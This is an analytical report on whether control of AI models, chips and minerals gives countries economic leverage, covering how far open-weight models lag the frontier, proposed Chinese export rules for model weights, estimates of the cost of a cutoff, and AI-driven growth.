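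Akimitsu cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for models towards a few firms. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that success reinforces itself. Access to computing power allows firms to build better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance further construction. Chips are scarce, and the richest companies can reserve them years in advance.

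Even leading AI developers have struggled to pay for infrastructure out of their own sales. Pirrone and colleagues estimate that annual infrastructure spending at six of them was nearly twice their annual revenue. They used language models to collect the figures and checked each one by hand, but the estimate still depends on what the companies and analysts had made public. Cloud companies supply much of the shortfall. Microsoft had put $13.8 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic.

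Models are the least concentrated stage by firm, which is surprising if economies of scale are this strong. This may be because investors are still covering the losses of companies that will eventually fail or merge, or because the concentration is one stage further back. Marciniak points out that several competing models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A customer who switches models may therefore still rely on the same few American data-centre owners.

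Economies of scale explain why there are few AI firms better than they explain why those firms are American. American companies probably lead because they already ran the world's cloud services, so they had the money, engineers and data centres when demand for AI arrived.

According to Pirrone and colleagues, a new leading-edge chip factory costs over $20 billion and takes five years to build, so a shortage can last for years even if governments are willing to pay.

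Mineral production became concentrated because cheaper Chinese supplies displaced other producers. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, for example, all used to produce gallium. Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the ore is more widely spread than the mining. Where figures exist, refining is even more concentrated than mining. China has about 1 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, but a private company has little reason to build one if the Chinese incumbent can cut its prices until the newcomer fails.

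### Why a large share may not bring leverage

The HHI leaves out much of what determines leverage. The index is about 5,000 both when two rival countries each hold half the market and when one country holds 71 percent and many tiny suppliers share the rest. If the input makes up 5 percent of a buyer's costs and the elasticity of substitution is 3, losing one of the two rivals raises those costs by 1.7 percent, while losing the country with 71 percent raises them by 3.1 percent. If the two rivals both banned sales, the buyer would have no supplier. For AI models, then, a country index of around 5,000 matters less than whether China would sell to the countries that the United States cut off.

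The index also measures current sales, not what other producers could supply if they had a reason to. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore-processing plants could yield five times the world's current gallium output if their owners installed recovery equipment. An index of 9,804 therefore indicates a great deal of leverage this year but perhaps much less in ten years.

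No country controls the whole AI supply chain. The United States leads in cloud computing, chip design and computing power, and shares the supply of models with China. But its chip designers need TSMC's factories and packaging, South Korean memory and ASML's machines, which gives American allies bargaining power. Akimitsu puts 92 percent of the most advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, though this figure is from a 2021 report and may be out of date. China refines most of the minerals and releases many models, but it has no equivalent of ASML. Pirrone and colleagues stress that these inputs cannot replace one another. If the Taiwanese factories stopped, extra electricity or data centres elsewhere would not make up for the lost chips.

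These dependencies, however, take effect at different speeds. Installed chips keep working when new shipments stop, while a provider can switch off a rented model the same day. The United States can therefore put immediate pressure on countries that rent its current generation of AI, even if it depends on other countries for the next one.

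## How easily can users replace a leading model?

If the US government cut foreign users off from American models, the main replacements would be open-weight models. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski describes Chinese laboratories as the world's dominant publishers of such models.

Test scores show how much worse a replacement would be, though they don't give the elasticity used in the leverage formula. Usage data show how many people have chosen a replacement even though it is worse.

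### How far behind the open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests, and 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points, so open models have improved at roughly the same rate as closed ones but have not caught up.

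The lag is often longer on particular skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking and related cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. Later readings in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at the long end of AISI's range. The think tank ORF Middle East reports that AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found an even longer lag for DeepSeek V4.

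| Skill | Tester | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | Best available, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models generally | about 7 months |
| General capability | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |

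The testers used different tasks, so the two cyber rows don't show that the lag grew between the summer and October.

The four-month figure may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may not reflect the models themselves, because private testers often rent open models from outside companies that may run them badly. If even half of the correction is valid, the general lag is closer to six months than four.

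The lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the open model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index in June 2026, reached that level only 3.4 months after a closed model did. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When a closed developer makes a big jump, open models immediately fall much further behind in ability, while the lag in months at first stays the same.

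### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well it could attack computer systems and rated it significantly below the latest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model scores higher the closer it gets to turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for the best earlier open model. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, on any of the flaws. This outcome lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, and the most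 capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that, on average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

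How K3 compares with the American models depends on the measure. It completes about 60 percent as many steps, gets about 40 percent of their ExploitBench score and finishes about 15 percent as many attacks. It scores zero on arbitrary code execution. Using a weaker model is a much greater disadvantage when every step must succeed than when a partial answer helps. A translator can correct a draft that is mostly right, but an attacker may have no use for half of a working attack.

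The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many such requests, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap an ordinary user would notice is therefore smaller than the measured one. K3's overall cyber score also rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error, and skill at hacking may be a poor predictor of how well K3 would do a company's accounts.

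### When a few months matter

A lag of several months is harmless in work that today's models already do well enough. A model that could sort invoices reliably in March can still do so in July, even if better models have come out since. ORF Middle East claims that Chinese open-weight models are already sufficient for most business tasks, but its article gives no test results to support this. Companies have a reason to test the models themselves, since DeepSeek V4 cost about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7.

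The lag harms users whose rivals have a better model. Suppose two software firms bid for the same contracts and only one can use a frontier model. The other may lose the work even if its model would have impressed its engineers a year ago, because customers compare the two firms with each other.

Cyber defence involves the same kind of rivalry. New hacking skills tend to appear first in closed models, whose developers can decide who uses them. Defenders with access can then find and repair flaws before an open model with similar skills reaches everyone, including attackers. By AISI's figures, this head start has shrunk to between 4 and 7 months. AISI warns that this gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A country without closed models would have no head start, because its defenders would get each new capability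 at the same time as their attackers.

Attackers do use open models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still rely on basic failings, such as default passwords and systems that haven't been updated. For now, a government can fix many of these failings without a frontier model.

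### What switching takes

Users need the hardware to run an open-weight model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which is about the total memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and users' requests need more memory on top of that. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the 2.8 terabytes but usually make the model somewhat less accurate. One such installation can serve a limited number of people at once, so a country that wanted to move all its hospitals and ministries to K3 would need many copies.

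Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that users in countries without such hardware can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers. But the lags of four to eight months apply to much larger models, so a country that falls back on a small version will probably be further behind.

Hardware is less of an obstacle for tasks whose requirements stay the same, because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Gomes cites a more than 280-fold drop in two years for models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

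A user without chips can rent a copy of an open model from a cloud company. For example, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, sells through Amazon's cloud, and Alibaba has arranged for Fireworks AI to host one of its Qwen models on Western infrastructure. But the US government has authority over American cloud companies, so the user might later have to find a data centre outside American control with spare capacity and move the weights there.

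The software has to change too. Pointing an application at a different model can be as simple as changing the address to which it sends requests. But instructions written for one model can give different results with another, so the company also has to retest everything it relies on, which is harder. A company that paid for a custom version of a closed model can't take that version along, and would have to train the open model on its own data, if it kept that data. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails could probably switch in an afternoon, while a bank whose regulator reviews changes to its systems might need many months. These times are guesses based on how such software works, and the real ones probably vary a great deal.

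Switching can also change who sees the user's documents. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps patients' records in-house. If it instead uses a Chinese developer's online service, the records go to that developer, and some governments and employers would forbid that.

American law could also make the replacement riskier to use. After K3's release, US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model, and threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If the US imposed sanctions, a European bank with American customers might decide that it couldn't use K3, even if it already had the weights on its own machines.

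ORF Middle East expects the United States to treat companies that build on Chinese models much as it treated buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment. Washington could increase its leverage this way without controlling the supply of Chinese models, by making them so expensive to use that they were no longer much of an alternative to American ones.

### What developers have already chosen

On the routing service OpenRouter, Chinese models grew from under 2 percent of weekly usage in October 2024 to over 45 percent in April 2026. By July, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about two thirds. The speed of this shift suggests that switching suppliers is routine, at least for developers who use OpenRouter.

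OpenRouter's users can probably switch models more easily than most, and the figures count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, rather than spending. Some of those tokens were free. In the spring, two Chinese models topped the service's coding rankings while their developers were giving programming tools free access to them.

The leverage formula uses shares of spending, and by that measure Chinese models look much less dominant. If they cost a seventh as much per token as the rest, their two thirds of the tokens would make up only about 22 percent of the spending. The true figure is probably higher, since many American models are cheaper than Claude Opus. Still, people who could switch with almost no effort seem to keep paying several times as much for American models for some of their work, presumably because they think the cheaper models aren't good enough for it.

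### An exit or a second dependence

Rohozinski sees downloadable models as a way out of American control. A country can take the weights, adapt them to its own languages and run them under its own laws. Researchers at McGill-NLP, a group in Montreal, adapted Qwen by training a version of it on 20 African languages.

On this view, open-weight models limit every supplier's leverage, even over countries that have never downloaded one. At most, a buyer that is cut off loses the frontier model's advantage over the best model it could run instead, and has to spend money and time switching. American officials who know this should expect the threat of a cutoff to achieve less, provided the target has the chips and the time to switch.

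ORF Middle East replies that buyers are choosing "between two kinds of dependencies". Developers who publish weights usually keep their training data and methods private, so a user can't easily rule out a hidden bias or a deliberate back door. Rohozinski similarly warns that a company outside China gives up some of its own judgement when it uses a Chinese model to assess its supply chain.

These risks are real, but they give China less leverage than an American provider has over its customers, because China could withhold only later versions and many users might manage without those for a long time. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries using Chinese releases as insurance against the United States are exposed if Beijing changes its mind, for instance after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

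### Will the Chinese models keep coming?

In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials from China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, relied on three unnamed sources. Two said the limits might apply only to future models.

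The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It would require a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- **Training:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations. No released Chinese model had reached that level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
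- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- **Rank:** the model is in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

Press accounts differ on the role of "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that bears on national security or the economy. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size and rank tests as applying to models trained on such data, while Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists training on it as a separate ground for control. Under either account, the rank test could cover almost any model good enough to replace a leading American one.

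The draft is milder than its thresholds suggest, because the ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the process as "immediate approval upon filing". Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

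Under the part of the rules already in force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the range of activities this covers remains unsettled. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television. China therefore still allows open releases, but it is setting up a system it could use to stop them later, much as it required licences for gallium exports before imposing a ban.

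Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. Alibaba may have withheld the weights because of the draft rules, or because a company that has spent heavily on a model can earn more by charging for access than by giving it away.

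The proposed limits exempt models that foreigners use through websites, apps and APIs, which let one company's software use another's model. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), this would apply even to models on the control list. The exemption keeps Chinese models available abroad, but in the form that a government can most easily interrupt. If Chinese developers kept their best weights at home and sold only online access, a Brazilian company that had left an American provider would again rely on a service that a foreign government could order its supplier to switch off.

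The draft does not cover weights that developers have already published, but those would slowly fall behind newer models. If developers published no more, a published model that trails the frontier by four months today would trail it by sixteen months in a year. How much that matters depends again on what the model is used for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, within eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A security team testing its own network with an eighteen-month-old model would have made almost no progress, while a clerk using the same model to sort invoices would have lost very little.

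## How much would an economy lose if it were cut off?

A government threatened with a cutoff has to add up losses across its whole economy, where some workers would barely notice and others could no longer do their jobs. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small shock to one producer, the loss to the economy is the size of the shock multiplied by the producer's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 4 percent of GDP and its productivity falls by 10 percent, GDP falls by about 0.4 percent.

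The rule works because firms keep buying an input until the last unit is worth roughly what it costs. A small shortage takes away only those last units, so their price is a fair measure of the loss. The same reasoning applies to an imported input such as AI, except that the calculation uses the country's spending on the input instead of the producer's sales.

That logic wrongly implies that electricity matters no more than Walmart, the American supermarket chain. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP, as Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. But a country that lost half its electricity would surely suffer far more than one that lost half its Walmarts.

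### When an input is hard to do without

Baqaee and Farhi explain the difference by treating Hulten's theorem as an approximation that gets worse as the shock grows. In a power shortage, shop signs might lose electricity first and operating theatres last, so each further unit lost does more damage than the one before. As supply shrinks, the price rises, and buyers who can't manage without electricity spend a growing share of their money on it.

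When an input's share of spending rises after a shock, Hulten's theorem understates the loss. The extra loss is about half the rise in that share multiplied by the size of the shock. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this correction nearly triples the estimated loss, from 0.23 percent of world output to 0.61 percent. If buyers can easily replace the input, its share of spending falls instead, and the theorem overstates the loss.

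The earlier estimates of what a cutoff would do to a buyer's costs assumed that AI stays at 5 percent of costs however expensive it becomes. That amounts to assuming an elasticity of exactly 1 between AI and everything else a firm uses. To relax the assumption, call this elasticity *e*, and let *R* be the multiple by which the effective price of AI rises in a cutoff. Then:

new costs ÷ old costs = (0.95 + 0.05 × R^(1−e))^(1/(1−e))

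When *e* is 1, the formula reduces to R^0.05, as before. The table uses the same 5 percent starting share and the same elasticity of 3 between rival AI suppliers.

| Dominant supplier's share | Costs rise by (*e* = 2) | Costs rise by (*e* = 1) | Costs rise by (*e* = 0.5) | Costs rise by (*e* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 17.4% |
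| 99% | 4.7% | 12.2% | 22.8% | 45.0% |

Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 adds 1.3 percentage points to the damage when the dominant supplier has 85 percent of the market, and 3.7 points when it has 95 percent. A country that can't do without AI therefore has more reason than others to want a second supplier, even a small one.

Nobody knows which column fits AI. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies of other inputs that put the elasticity well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, over a few years. They also note that products from rival firms within one industry are usually much easier to substitute for each other. AI could be similar, with users switching easily between models but struggling to work without any.

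But AI also does work that people can do, which could put *e* above 1. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.8 for *e* between information technology and labour in the United States. They add that *e* may be much higher for tasks that machines can take over, so they run their model of barriers to foreign investment in AI with values from 0.5 to 2.5. In that model, *e* affects the losses more than any other parameter. The model gives AI equipment a weight of 10 to 20 percent in production, so its results describe an economy that uses AI very heavily.

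If *e* is 2, losing every AI model in the world would raise costs by only 5.3 percent, because people and older software would take over the work. This holds only if firms still have those people and that software.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas is the best comparison from another input. Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas in 2020, and Germany had no terminal of its own for receiving gas by ship. On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that a sudden stop would leave Germany's GDP between 0.5 and 3 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

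Bachmann and colleagues expected new imports to replace only a little of the Russian gas, leaving Germany short of about half its usual supply. Power stations could burn coal instead, which would reduce the shortfall for everyone else to 30 percent. Their full model of trade between industries and countries gave an economic loss of 0.2 to 0.3 percent. They accepted that this model might overstate how easily gas could be replaced, and added a simpler calculation, which gave a loss of 2.2 percent with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.1 between gas and everything else.

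Other forecasters expected much larger losses. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent of GDP, and an IMF comparison lists an April forecast of 5 percent from Germany's central bank. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

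The two sides disagreed mainly about substitution. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate this with an economy that spends 1 percent of its income on gas and loses 20 percent of its supply:

- **Elasticity of 0:** output falls by 20 percent, because a fifth of the workers and machines have no gas to work with.
- **Elasticity of 0.05:** output falls by 2.7 percent.
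- **Elasticity of 1:** output falls by 0.2 percent.

Even very poor substitutes prevent most of the damage in this example. Moll and colleagues argue that industry leaders underestimated substitution because they were thinking about single production processes. A glassworks can't switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight, but it may manage within months, and its customers can buy foreign glass in the meantime. Importing glass in effect imports the gas used to make it. A country cut off from American AI could similarly buy software or designs that foreign firms had made with it, unless the ban covered those too.

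Russia reduced the flow of gas through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. Between July and the following March, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years, and its industry used 26 percent less. Output of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 percent, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. German GDP shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

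Two of those three economists had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. They also remember its range as 1 to 3 percent rather than 0.5 to 3. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that events had confirmed the forecast but thought good policy was key. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), Germany paid households and firms lump sums based on their past gas use, so they still saved money by using less. A price cap would have weakened the incentive to look for substitutes.

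*Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (Krebs and Weber, 2024) estimates the cost at about 4 percent of GDP in one year and reports the largest fall in real wages in Germany's post-war history. It also shows that Germany's net gas imports rose slightly in 2022 because the country passed much less gas on to its neighbours. A full gas shortage therefore never happened. *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo* (Geerolf, 2023) had already argued that the method behind the low forecasts was biased towards small losses.

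The 4 percent covers the whole energy crisis, including high world prices that would have hurt Germany even if Russian gas had kept flowing, so it doesn't refute the forecast of up to 3 percent for the cutoff alone. Still, "manageable" seems rather optimistic. Krebs also had a forecast to defend, having written one of the studies that predicted a loss of 12 percent. By either account, the outcome was much closer to the low forecasts than to his.

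An AI cutoff could be more damaging than Germany's loss of gas, because Germany lost a fairly small part of its supply. In the simpler calculation, with gas at 1 percent of spending and an elasticity of 0.1, a 30 percent shortfall reduces output by 2.3 percent. With a 50 percent shortfall, the same formula gives a loss of about 18 percent. An American ban could take away well over half of a country's AI, at least at first. The elasticity for AI is probably higher than 0.1, though, because most organisations were working without these models a few years ago.

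Stored gas also helped Germany. Its stores were about 65 percent full at the end of the winter, and Moll and colleagues estimate that they would have been about 25 percent full even if Russian supplies had stopped in March. Users can't store access to a rented AI model, and most lack the chips to run an open-weight model as a backup.

Fear of a cutoff influenced Germany before the gas stopped. According to Moll and colleagues, the government kept buying Russian gas because it expected a catastrophe, and many observers thought it also took a softer line on sanctions and support for Ukraine. Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany's leaders probably overestimated their dependence. That gave Russia more leverage than the real loss justified, because a government responds to the loss it expects. The companies that rely most on an input have an interest in making the loss sound large, and governments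 often have to ask them for an estimate.

### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

There is much less direct evidence about AI. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Italy imposed the block on itself, but because it began suddenly, economists could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria, France and Spain. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record some output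 in the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose.

ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and beginners may have spent more time on those answers than they saved. The extra output shrank over the next two days, so it doesn't show that the country would have gained from a permanent ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early version of the study, reported a much more dramatic result. It found that in the first two working days after the ban, the chance that a user who listed an employer would publish a finished piece of software on a given day fell by around 50 percent, from a base of about 2.4 percent. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50 percent figure is no longer a good guide to what the ban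 did.

*Beyond Code* (2025) compares matched groups of open-source developers and reports that productivity in Italy fell 6.4 percent during the ban, then returned to its earlier level after the ban ended. The result may differ from Kreitmeir and Raschky's because it covers the ban period rather than the first four working days, or because the developers were different.

Even the larger loss, a 6.4 percent drop in programmers' productivity, is small for a whole economy. If it affected all programmers and they produced 2 percent of a country's output, national output would fall by about 0.13 percent, by Hulten's theorem. Programmers were among the earliest heavy users of these tools, so most other workers probably lost less.

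But the ban left plenty of substitutes. Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that more of them used one. Losing one product for a month is therefore a poor guide to losing every American model. The same ban would probably hurt more today, because many programmers now hand over whole tasks to AI, whereas in 2023 they mostly asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers.

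### What a cutoff would cost now

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, expects the European Union to be spending about €1 trillion a year on AI tokens within five to ten years, equal to a tenth of its present labour costs. He considers this estimate conservative, according to udn's *AI自主抗衡大國／多國布局主權AI 防美中牽制* (2026), a Taiwanese news article that takes the figure from an interview with The Economist. He also warned that most of the money would go to American cloud companies and that the outflow could weaken the euro.

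Mensch has a commercial interest in the forecast, because Mistral sells a European alternative to American models and stands to gain if governments fear a huge foreign bill. His figure also requires European employers to find AI worth a tenth of what they now pay their workers. They might if AI took over much of office work, but tokens could also become so cheap that the same work would cost much less.

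The EU's GDP is about €18 trillion, so €1 trillion would be between 5 and 6 percent of it, close to the table's 5 percent. The table's losses therefore roughly apply to the Europe that Mensch expects in the 2030s. In that Europe, a supplier with 85 percent of the market could raise costs by about 6 percent if *e* were 0.5.

Today's spending is presumably far lower than his forecast. Suppose it is a tenth of his figure, or €100 billion a year, which is probably too high. AI would then make up about 0.5 percent of the economy's costs. With *e* at 0.5, losing suppliers with 85 percent of the market would raise costs by about 0.6 percent, or roughly €110 billion a year. Losing suppliers with 95 percent would raise them by about 1.1 percent, or roughly €200 billion. In either case, a demand that cost Europe more than the cutoff would not be worth accepting.

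The estimate assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone who switches. If they had no spare computing power and Europe's use of AI fell by 90 percent, the loss would be about 4 percent of output for as long as the shortage lasted, with the same 0.5 percent share and elasticity. The loss would be much larger if *e* were closer to zero. In a realistic cutoff, the loss might start near 4 percent and fall towards the lower estimate as users found substitutes.

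National statistics also suggest that the lasting loss would be modest for now. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) reports that researchers are beginning to identify AI's effect in American productivity and employment data, but that these findings remain contested. Economists would agree more easily if AI had already made the economy much more productive. An economy that can go back to its old ways of working can't permanently lose much more from giving up AI than it gained from adopting it.

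Going back to older methods could still be costly. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around a model may lose more in the first weeks of a cutoff than the model ever saved it, because the old staff have left and the old software no longer works with the rest of its systems. Losses would also be uneven. A loss of half a percent of national output could barely affect farmers but cause a crisis for software companies, which would then press their government to give in.

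A cutoff would cost much more if Mensch's forecast came true and AI's share of costs rose tenfold. But a country could also become more dependent on AI without spending much more on it. When an input is hard to replace and its price falls, buyers use more of it while spending a smaller share of their budgets on it. The price of tokens at a given level of ability has been falling quickly. A country could therefore put AI into every office and hospital, see its AI spending stay at 1 or 2 percent of GDP, and conclude from Hulten's theorem that it had little to lose. To test that conclusion, it would have to check how many of those offices and hospitals could still work without the models.

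## Could AI-driven growth make the dependence lasting?

Losing access to advanced AI would probably do most countries fairly little economic harm today, because they spend little on it and many of their workers could manage without it. Some analysts expect this to change. If AI speeds up research and production mainly in the country that controls it, that country could grow so much richer than the others that they would have little left to bargain with.

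Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he expected frontier models to become "a really important input into your economy". In his account, a firm with the best model finds a better design a few months before its rivals. It builds the design, feeds the results back into the model and starts on the next version while its rivals are still working on the first. If the cycles are fast enough, a lead of a few months compounds into a large one.

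Leicht accepts that Europeans might still get richer in this future. But he worries that the United States could cut them off with much less harm to itself than any harm they could threaten in return. If it then wanted a military base or a natural resource, Europeans could hardly refuse.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar argument about chips. A country's power used to depend on its wealth and population. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can in effect add workers by adding chips, and the countries with the most chips could outcompete the rest. The paper asserts this without modelling it, and Leicht doesn't estimate the size of the growth gap either.

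### How fast a country would have to grow

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it grew at 10 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, its share would reach about 39 percent after ten years and 55 percent after twenty. The other countries would fall behind without getting poorer, since by then they would produce about 80 percent more than they do now.

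| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 29% | 33% |
| 10% | 6% | 33% | 41% |
| 10% for five years, then 3% | 3% | 32% | 32% |
| 10% | 3% | 39% | 55% |
| 30% | 3% | 77% | 97% |

People in the AI industry forecast growth this fast. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 percent or more. But the leader's share depends on the gap between countries' growth rates, and if they all grew at 10 percent, no country's share would change.

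A larger share of world output gives the leading country some leverage even if no one's need for AI changes. Suppose a complete break in trade would cost the leader and the rest of the world the same amount, equal to 2 percent of world output each. If the leader produced 25 percent of world output, it would lose 8 percent of its income and the others would lose less than 3 percent of theirs. If it produced 55 percent, it would lose 3.6 percent and the others would lose 4.4 percent. But in practice the leader would threaten countries one or a few at a time, and the United States already has the larger economy in nearly every such dispute.

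Tom Davidson considers a more extreme outcome, which he calls speculative, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can spend its output on building more of them, which produce more output, so its growth rate keeps rising. In Davidson's simple model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so the biggest economy's share of world output grows until it produces almost everything. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

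But if the other countries trade freely with each other, they grow as a single economy with 75 percent of world output and outgrow the United States. So the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an AI boom could give the United States that much, and compares it to the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. He writes that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is 200 percent, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

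No country can make everything it needs, and Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would cause large losses. He imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. He argues that a few bad weeks or months might seem minor if output were about to double every year or faster. But the losses might be unequal, because output could fall further in a United States without ASML's machines and TSMC's factories than in the countries that still had them.

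### The tasks that hold growth back

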